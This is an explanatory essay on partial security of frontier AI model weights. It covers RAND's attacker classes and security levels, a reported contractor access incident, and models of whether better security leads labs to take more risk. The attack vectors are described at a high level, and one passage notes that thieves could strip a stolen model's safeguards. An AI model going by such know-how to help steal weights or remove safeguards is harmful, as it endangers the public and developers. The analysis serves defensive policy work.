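# Complacency and risk compensation from partial security of AI model weights

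## What does partial weight security protect, and what is the worry about it?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A chatbot uses billions of them to compute its answer to a question. Anyone who copies the weights can run and modify the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models therefore keep those weights on guarded servers and sell only the use of them.

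Partial security for AI model weights stops some attackers and slows others, but by public estimates it would not hold indefinitely against a top-tier state. Hardly anyone doubts that it is better than no security if nothing else changes. The worry is that developers and officials who feel protected, or who really are somewhat better protected, may respond by building more dangerous models, looking less hard for intruders, or promising more than they can deliver. The opposing view is that competition sets the pace of AI development, so developers would take the same risks with weaker security, and any delay to a thief is a clear gain.

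### What a thief gets

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND. The study focused on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

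A training recipe is little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A thief can also remove the model's safeguards, because much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

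A developer can cut off someone who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It could do so because the weights had never left its servers. If the contractors had copied the weights, revoking the key would not have stopped them from using the models.

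RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of deliberate theft as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

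### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software or stolen passwords. Others include bribery, having a spy apply for a job, tampering with a supplier's code and, at the most extreme, military takeover. Some exotic attacks are inexpensive. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand.

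| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of security |
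| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Complete network isolation, eight layers |

Even the definitions of the security levels are tentative. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level covers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts broadly agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state operation with top priority.

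Strength in one place also does not make up for weakness in another. RAND's example is a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, which can undermine an otherwise comprehensive security system. A developer can therefore add dozens of controls, and report them honestly, without making the easiest attack any harder. RAND's security levels are benchmarks for calibration, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer's claim to be at SL3 is a judgement, and competent assessors could disagree about it.

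### Where protection stood in 2026

RAND has since described the middle of the scale in more detail. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls adapted from the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and are designed to be put in place step by step within six to twelve months. A developer that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. The controls would then protect it against organised crime and its own insiders, but they are not designed to stop leading intelligence services.

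Work on the top of the scale is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft written with security staff from the AI companies. It would cut the whole development network off from the outside world and put the weights in "enclaves" inside that network, where only approved and signed code can run. A physical cap on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other measure failed. A major drawback is that large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

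The aim is to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's AI chips fall short of the draft's requirements. They do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against attacks by a state.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) called it impossible to say exactly which security level developers have reached, and noted only that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2". Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, guessed in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further down. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April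 2026, puts frontier companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, but gives no method for the estimate. These two outside estimates are consistent with slow improvement, but they are impressions, and an average can hide the developers that lag behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

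Some companies say openly that their protection has limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, which ties required safeguards to its models' abilities. The policy's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It does not cover a state that targets Anthropic specifically and builds a new attack to do so. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap adds that the company will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including model theft.

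### Delay is not prevention

Partial security lowers the chance of theft in any given period, but the risk still accumulates. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of theft each month. Its chance of getting through a year without a theft is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%, so the chance of at least one theft is 72%. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 3%, the yearly chance falls to 31%, a large improvement. Over three years, though, the chance of theft is 67%, nearly as high as the one-year chance under the weaker security. In general, if the monthly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one theft in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches 100% as *n* grows for any *p* above zero.

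Repeated attempts have the same effect. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and it warns that the overall chance of success rises with more attempts. It says the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. They spread these over many targets, but if one developer faced 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

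These calculations assume that the chance of a breach is the same every month and doesn't depend on what happened before, which isn't true of real attacks. A defence may be beyond a given attacker's ability, in which case a first year without a breach is good evidence that the second will pass without one too. Or the attacker may learn, making a breach more likely over time. Nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate the true rates, and perhaps nobody inside them can either.

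Delaying theft can still be enough to protect a developer's lead. If a model leads the field for six months and then becomes ordinary, only a theft in those six months would take away that lead, and the better security in the example cuts the chance of one from 47% to 17%. Delay helps less against misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after its successors arrive. The extra months are therefore most useful if somebody uses them to prepare, for instance by repairing the software the model could attack. AI Frontiers makes a similar case for the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

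### The worry as a chain

The case against relying on partial security has four links:

1. Security is partial.
2. People believe it is stronger than it is, or they respond rationally to the real gain.
3. They build riskier models, neglect detection or overstate their protection.
4. The change in behaviour cancels much of the gain.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. Security may be complete for practical purposes if a model is too weak for a capable state to try to steal. People may judge their protection correctly and find the improvement too small to affect their plans. An executive may be wrong about how safe the weights are and still train the same model she would have trained anyway, because a rival's release date determines hers. This is the main argument against the worry, and a survey showing that executives are overconfident would not refute it. Finally, behaviour may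 change, but by too little to matter.

Whether risk compensation matters depends on the offset, the share of a measure's safety gain that changed behaviour cancels. If the harm from a theft at the invented developer counts as 100, better security lowers the expected harm over a year from 72 to 31. If the developer then builds a model whose theft would do 50% more harm, the expected harm rises to 46. The offset is a little over a third, and the security was still well worth having. Theft of the new model would have to do about 2.3 times as much harm to cancel the gain entirely, and beyond that the public would have been safer with the weaker security. Developers can therefore take more risk when they feel secure without security making things worse overall.

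### Four things that are easy to confuse

Complacency is reduced vigilance that follows from believing oneself protected. For example, a developer might install a hardware cap on data leaving its weight servers, and its staff, trusting the cap, might let security alerts pile up unread. Even if the developer takes on no riskier projects, an intruder would then have a longer dwell time, the time between entry and discovery, in which to look for another way out. Security engineers have a design rule against this called "assume breach", under which they treat the attacker as already inside, so that detection, containment and response matter as much as prevention. RAND includes a similar requirement in SL3, where defenders must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities.

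Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made, or seems to have made, an activity safer. For example, a company's staff read every alert and its board understands precisely how much less likely theft has become, so the board approves a model with strong knowledge of biological weapons that it would otherwise have shelved. No one is mistaken about the facts, and the decision may even be reasonable for the company, depending on how its gains and losses change with the risk it takes.

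Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. A developer whose model is good at hacking would lose revenue if a thief took it, but the hospitals and banks the thief then attacked would bear much of the damage. If the developer spends little on protecting the model because it would not bear those victims' losses, that is moral hazard, and it can happen without any improvement in security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property. Risk compensation, by contrast, could occur even in a company that bore all the losses itself.

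Security theater consists of measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. For example, a developer might put guards and badge gates in the lobby where visiting officials will see them, while leaving an old copy of the weights on a test server that half the engineering staff can access. The gates alone only waste money, but they become dangerous when a board or ministry approves a riskier model because of them.

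## When would better security lead a lab to take more risk?

A lab that judges its security correctly can still respond to an improvement by taking so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely. The economist Philip Trammell showed this with a model of a single AI lab with no rivals. The model covers AI catastrophe in general and fits weight theft imperfectly, but it is the simplest way to see which facts about a lab determine whether this happens.

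### One lab with no rivals

In Trammell's model, outsiders first set the level of protection, *S*. The lab then chooses how capable a system to build, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>, so a system with no capability is perfectly safe, and the risk from any other system rises with capability and falls with protection. The lab receives *C* + *k* if it avoids a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Trammell measures capability by its value to the lab, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit to the payoff. The constant *k* is the value the lab puts on building nothing. It is positive if the lab would rather build nothing than suffer the catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case.

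The lab chooses *C* to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> × (*C* + *k*)

A little more capability raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. Its best choice is therefore *C* = *S* − *k*, or nothing at all if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this back into the first factor gives the chance of avoiding a catastrophe:

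e<sup>−(1 − *k*/*S*)</sup>

If *k* is positive, this chance falls as protection improves. Doubling *S* halves the danger added by each step in capability, so the lab doubles *C* + *k*. Since *k* is fixed, *C* must more than double, which raises the danger, *C*/*S*.

Here is how it works out when *k* = 1:

| Situation | Actual protection (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
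| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| Better protection, no response | 4 | 1 | 78% |
| Better protection, lab responds | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| Better protection, capability capped at 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 69% |
| No better protection, but lab believes *S* is 4 | 2 | 3 | 22% |

If the lab didn't change its behaviour, doubling the protection would cut the chance of disaster from 39% to 22%. With the lab's response, the chance rises to 53%. The offset is nearly 180%, meaning that the response adds nearly 1.8 times as much risk as the protection removes. The lab is still better off, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. If it had left *C* at 1, its payoff would have risen only to 1.56.

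The lab in the last row has made a mistake that leaves it with a true expected payoff of 0.89, less than the 1 it would have had by building nothing. So even a completely selfish lab has a reason to find out how good its protection is. Overconfidence makes a lab respond more to an improvement when the lab overestimates the improvement itself. A lab that always thinks it is twice as safe as it is will take too much risk both before and after an improvement, but its response to the improvement won't necessarily be larger.

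Two conditions make a more than full offset likely. The first is that *k* is above zero. If *k* were zero, the lab would keep its chance of avoiding disaster at 37% however good its protection became, and the offset would be exactly 100%. (The 37% is specific to the curve e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>. With 1 − *C*<sup>2</sup>/*S*, the chance would be two-thirds, but it would still be constant.) If *k* were negative, because the lab thought life without AI worse than the catastrophe, the offset would be only partial.

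The other condition is that safety worries hold capability far below the level the lab would choose if safety were no concern. Every lab has such a level, because at some point more capability costs more than it brings in. In the table's fourth row it is 1.5, and the offset drops to just over half. As *S* rises from 2 to 2.5, the lab raises *C* from 1 to 1.5, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 55%. After that the lab has no reason to raise *C* further, so more security only improves the chance, which is back to 61% by the time *S* reaches 3. A small improvement in security can therefore make disaster more likely even when a large enough one would make it less likely.

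Trammell suggests that aviation went through both phases. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, passengers had little to gain from reckless flying beyond a few saved minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket, and further safety work made each flight much safer.

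### Reading "catastrophe" as theft

To apply Trammell's model to weights, let *S* be the lab's security and let the catastrophe be a theft that ends in disaster. The model's payoffs fit this case worst. In the model, the lab receives nothing after a catastrophe, because nobody does. A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, its staff and most of its customers, while much of the harm falls on other people. The thief may also do things the lab never would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that malicious actors with stolen weights would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give AI companies reasons to deploy their models safely.

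Suppose the lab would keep half its payoff after a disastrous theft. With capability capped at 1.5, it would build the most capable system it could even at *S* = 2, and the chance of avoiding disaster would be only 47%. Doubling its security would raise that to 69%, with no offset from extra risk-taking, because the lab would already be at the cap. Moral hazard makes the starting position worse here but the added security more valuable. In the original table, the lab's gain from taking more risk outweighed its own share of the danger, but that gain would not compensate outsiders who bear the harm and see little of the benefit.

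A second problem is that a catastrophe in the model is equally bad at any level of capability, but theft of a stronger AI model would usually do more damage. The chances in the table therefore understate how much worse the third row is than the first.

In the model, doubling *S* also makes every system safer in the same proportion, however capable it is. Real weight security doesn't work that way, since RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop. Defences against criminal gangs do a lot for a system that only criminal gangs would try to steal, but much less for one that a leading intelligence service has made a top priority. Suppose better security raises *S* from 2 to 4 only for systems with *C* up to 1.2, because more capable systems attract attackers it can't stop. The lab's best choice of *C* is then exactly 1.2, the chance of disaster falls from 39% to 26%, and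 the offset is about 22%.

The partial nature of weight security is an advantage here. A lab that knows the limits of its protection has little reason to exceed them, whereas protection that covered every model equally would lead it to go much further. This fits Trammell's general advice to look for measures that add safety to the systems a lab was going to build anyway, but not to the ones it was holding back. The advantage exists only if the lab knows those limits. A lab that believes controls designed for criminals will also stop a state is in the last row of the table.

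A lab also gets the full benefit of better security until its next model is ready, because it can't immediately replace its current model with a riskier one. Trammell thinks such lags are one reason researchers usually find that safety measures help. The lags also make it easy to miss an increase in risk-taking that comes a year or two later.

Finally, the model leaves out any protection that the lab pays for itself. If a government helped a lab guard its weights, the lab might spend less on its own security. This crowding out would reduce the gain from the government's help even if the lab built the same AI model.

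### Is there any restraint to give up?

Probably the best objection to applying Trammell's model to AI is one commenter's argument that labs show no "meaningful restraint" for better safety to loosen. In the commenter's view, labs build as fast as they can and may well continue until they succeed or fail disastrously. If so, the second condition fails, and safety work reduces risk without leading labs to take more. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but he expected this to change once labs could build systems with enormous benefits and enormous risks, which would give them a reason to hold back.

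By 2026 the heads of the leading labs were at least talking about holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at that January's World Economic Forum in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

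These statements describe what the companies would do if their rivals did the same, so they fall short of restraint in Trammell's sense. Laboratory evidence also suggests that danger alone does little to restrain people in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when their own maximum risk was set at 0.9, the highest level tested. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The participants were playing a simplified game and had no company to lose, so the result is better evidence about the effect of competition than about how any particular board would act.

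Better security can reduce a lab's caution only where that caution comes from fear of theft. If a lab is holding back a model because the model might deceive its users, better security gives it no reason to stop. Nor will it speed up a lab that has slowed down because of rising costs. The question is therefore whether there are models that a lab would build or release if it trusted its security, but is holding back because it doesn't. Frontier safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for them, since they make some models conditional on stronger protection.

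### What competition changes

Rivals can make the offset larger or remove it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models several companies competing to build a risky technology, where each can get a more capable system by accepting more danger. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Robert Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer, every company adopts it, and a few years later the systems are as dangerous as ever.

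The discovery let each company build the same system more safely, or a better system at the old level of danger. A company that chose the first option risked losing to one that chose the second. In the model, this pressure can erase the whole safety benefit. The model also has a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so for them a safety improvement always reduces risk. But small improvements may lead fairly careful companies, which are some way short of the boundary, to become reckless. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious.

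This is the same pattern as Trammell's cap, and it strengthens the restraint objection. If competition already has the labs moving as fast as they can, as the defenders of weight security say, then a security upgrade adds no extra risk. It is inconsistent to claim both that labs are racing recklessly and that better security will make them much more reckless.

The two models differ on how likely an offset above 100% is. Trammell thinks one should typically expect it when his two conditions hold. Modeling Cooperation considers higher total risk an edge case in the competitive model and "highly unlikely to apply in practice", partly because it requires the safety improvement to work equally well at all levels of performance. The simplest version of Trammell's model makes a similar assumption. Weight security protects less capable AI models best, so Modeling Cooperation's view seems the better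 guide here, at least for labs that understand how well their weights are protected.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of scale with a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the model's starting values, the labs put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, that chance would fall to 63%. Instead, they speed up, putting 61% of their computing power into capability, and the chance falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. For larger improvements in safety research, it cancels between 26% and 34%.

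In this model, the offset is far from complete. Most of the pressure to go fast comes from the prize for leading the market, not from feeling safe. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole race. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from competition for the prize, 0.005 from each lab counting only its own third of the shared danger, and the rest from ordinary impatience. Pace also matters more than safety effort. If every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54% in a race but 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September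 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real labs. The 75%, for example, is a judgement taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, which destroys every lab's stake. Theft from one lab might not harm its rivals, so fear of theft would restrain the industry less, and better security would have less caution to remove.

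In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh draw a distinction that matters for security, between lowering the danger and making safety progress faster. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is above the threshold, and likelier the further above it gets. Both firms always race when the danger is low, the leader waits for safety to catch up when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Lowering the danger at any given distance above the threshold therefore favours racing, while a faster-rising threshold favours waiting because the leader has less time to wait.

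A security upgrade that makes theft less likely today is like a fall in the danger, which gives a lab a reason to press on. But a believable timetable for much stronger security is like a faster-rising threshold, so it is a reason to wait. The draft SL5 standard described earlier aims to give labs the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029. In principle, it might make a lab more patient until that security exists and less patient afterwards.

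A pause also protects less against theft than against an accident. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends when development stops. A firm in that model, even one with no rivals, stops only when the proportional gain from more capability has fallen to the rate of danger, which is Trammell's condition in another form. But weights stay on the lab's servers during a pause, and thieves can keep trying to steal them. A lab that paused because it feared theft would still need better security, and the pause would give it time to install some.

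Security could also make a lab more careful. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) analyze a model in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Making that power cheaper for everyone lowers safety if better performance makes systems much harder to make safe, and raises it otherwise. But if one developer gets its computing power cheaply enough, the others can't keep up, and the leader can make its system as safe as it likes. Security keeps theft from closing the gap between a leader and its pursuers, so it may let the leader slow down without losing its place. In the model, though, a small advantage can reduce safety before a large one improves it, and partial security might protect only a small advantage.

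All of these results depend on the models' assumptions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety standard can backfire when it applies only to the specialist firms that adapt a general AI system, while adequate standards for both the specialists and the system's creator improve safety and performance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds no backfiring in a model that includes competition between downstream firms, and attributes the earlier result to a simplified treatment of costs. *information in risky technology races*, a summary of another race model, cautions against updating too strongly on any one model, "including our own!" The models can help identify what a claim about risk compensation depends on, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

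### The climber and the lock

There is a more radical argument, in which safety measures do harm even if nobody reacts to them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The same reasoning applied to AI has four premises:

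1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion. They challenge the reader to identify the false premise, and they think this is surprisingly hard.

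Optimists deny the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or devices, and because near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, which doing damage does not. If AI strengthened both the safeguards and the dangers, the balance between them would fluctuate, and at some point the dangers would exceed the safeguards.

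Others deny the second premise because they think we can limit the damage of a failure. The philosophers reply that this meets the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as death, cannot be undone. Measures to limit damage may also postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. But the philosophers concede that some measures both delay a failure and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab if she fell, and they could well be a good idea.

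A third group of critics accept that the first failure will be worse but argue that its severity is the wrong measure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but you should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one.

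They also say that their argument does not apply to all safety measures. One exception is locking your front door, which "does not help develop more powerful or dangerous burglaries". Weight security seems to be like a lock in this way, since it adds nothing to the model's abilities or the thief's. But people with good locks may keep more jewellery at home, and a lab that trusts its security may keep a more dangerous model on its servers. If so, the third premise holds and weight security works like chalk. This risk compensation depends on whether fear of theft was holding the lab back.

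The third premise can also hold without any change in behaviour, because models improve with time. Suppose a model stolen this year would do 1 unit of harm, next year's model 2 units and the following year's 4. Thieves take all three if security is weak, but only the last if it is better. The first successful theft then does four times as much harm, as the argument implies, but the total harm falls from 7 to 4. A lab that loses its weights goes on building models, and the thief can come back for the next one. In this respect weight theft is much more like the case of the village, the town and the city than that of the climber, whose fall ends her climb.

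An early theft could still do some good as a warning. If losing the first model would prompt the lab to protect the other two successfully, the total harm would be 1, and the better security would have done damage by delaying that warning. But the lab would have to notice the theft, recognise what it had lost, and respond before the thief returned. It could easily miss the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

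The second premise depends on what makes a stolen model harmful. If the harm comes from the model's absolute power, a later theft is worse because the thief gets a better model. But a later theft may be no worse if the harm comes from the thief's position relative to the frontier. For example, a company that is always eight months behind a lab gains eight months by stealing its weights, whether it does so this year or next. Keeping the company out for a year therefore doesn't make a later theft more harmful.

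Misuse falls somewhere between the two. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous to the extent that defenders have not already found and fixed the same flaws, so the danger depends on the model's power relative to current defences. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a similar measure, in which danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold. Suppose models gain ten points of power a year. If defences gain twelve, delaying a theft by a year both postpones the harm and leaves the stolen model with less of an advantage over defences. If defences gain only five, a theft next year will be worse than one today. Even then, security that delays theft is harmful only if the earlier theft would have prevented the later one.

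## How large is risk compensation where it has been measured?

Most attempts to measure risk compensation concern cars, and the best known found that riskier driving offset about 100% of the safety benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman studied American accident records from 1947 to 1972 and concluded in 1975 that the car safety rules of the 1960s had not lowered the highway death rate. Vrolix (2006) reports in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman also found more accidents that damaged property and a shift in the burden of accidents from drivers to pedestrians. Peltzman argued that safer cars made fast or reckless driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers did more of it.

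Peltzman's result depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and national death rates can't show whether any particular driver sped up. A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers go faster, pedestrians and everyone else outside the car are worse off. Weight security, unlike a seat belt, also protects outsiders, because preventing a theft protects the people the thief would have harmed. Outsiders are most exposed if a lab responds to better security by taking a risk that weight security doesn't reduce, such as selling access to a model that customers could misuse.

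Later researchers watched drivers directly, and their results for seat belts are mixed. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers measured driving there and in Nova Scotia before and after the law, and found no evidence that Newfoundland's drivers had started to go faster or leave smaller gaps. But ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article by a safety researcher, describes a Dutch road test in which habitual non-users wore belts at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without a belt.

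These two results are compatible. A law covers everyone, including people who already wore belts, so a strong response from a reluctant minority could disappear in the average. The ISHN article, written by a researcher who had studied risk compensation with go-karts, argues that the effect is real but does not cancel the benefit. It points out that American football players take more risks in protective gear but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

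### Brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes probably provide the best evidence for a large offset on ordinary roads. They stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, and they did well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by the German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl, used them to test the psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If the theory is right, a safety measure that doesn't change the target will have an offset of 100% in the long run. In the part of the study done at a Munich taxi company, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them.

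American crash studies had similar results. In those summarised by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the safety advantage of cars with anti-lock brakes. Some researchers suggested that people were driving these cars faster.

But part of such an offset can occur even if nobody drives more recklessly. In crash records from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind it less time to react. The British laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women in cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the brakes worked. It suggested that some drivers might be physically less able to use them properly.

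Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but within a year the accident rate had returned to its previous level. This is good evidence that people become more careful when they feel in danger, but weaker evidence that they keep to a fixed target level of risk, because by the end of the year Swedes had learned to drive on the right and most of the extra danger was gone.

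The strongest evidence for a large behavioural response apparently comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) both found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing has the features that should produce a large offset under Trammell's model. Drivers gain a great deal from going a little faster or passing a little closer, and fear of a crash is one of the main things holding them back. An ordinary commuter has less to gain, perhaps a few minutes, and is usually also held back by speed limits and traffic.

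If labs resemble racing drivers, the commuter studies will understate how much labs respond to better security. Labs compete as hard as racing drivers do, but fear of theft may not slow them the way fear of a crash slows a driver on a bend.

### Masks, helmets and a dead horse

Some public health researchers want to abandon the theory of risk compensation. In July 2020, when more than 160 countries required or recommended face coverings against Covid-19, critics warned that masks would create a false sense of security. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, replied that the theory might be the greater threat, since it could put governments off measures that work. Barry Pless, a professor at McGill University, had already called risk compensation "a dead horse that no longer needs to be beaten", according to a University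 of Cambridge announcement.

Critics predicted that drugs to prevent HIV and vaccination against HPV would lead people to have more unprotected sex. According to Behaviour Change by Design (2020), a Cambridge research group, the evidence shows no discernible risk compensation at the population level.

This is a good argument against withholding a useful measure because of a speculative side effect, and it would apply to opposing weight security on those grounds. It is less reassuring about individual developers. If one patient in a thousand becomes reckless, the average hardly changes and the programme is still a success. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and if one of them responded badly, it could do much of the damage that the others' security prevented.

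Studies of masks since 2020 have not settled the matter. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. They rated nine of the papers as high quality, 33 as medium and five as low. The answer depended heavily on the method:

- In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one.
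- In 5 of 6 field experiments, people kept the same distance or a greater one when masks were in use.

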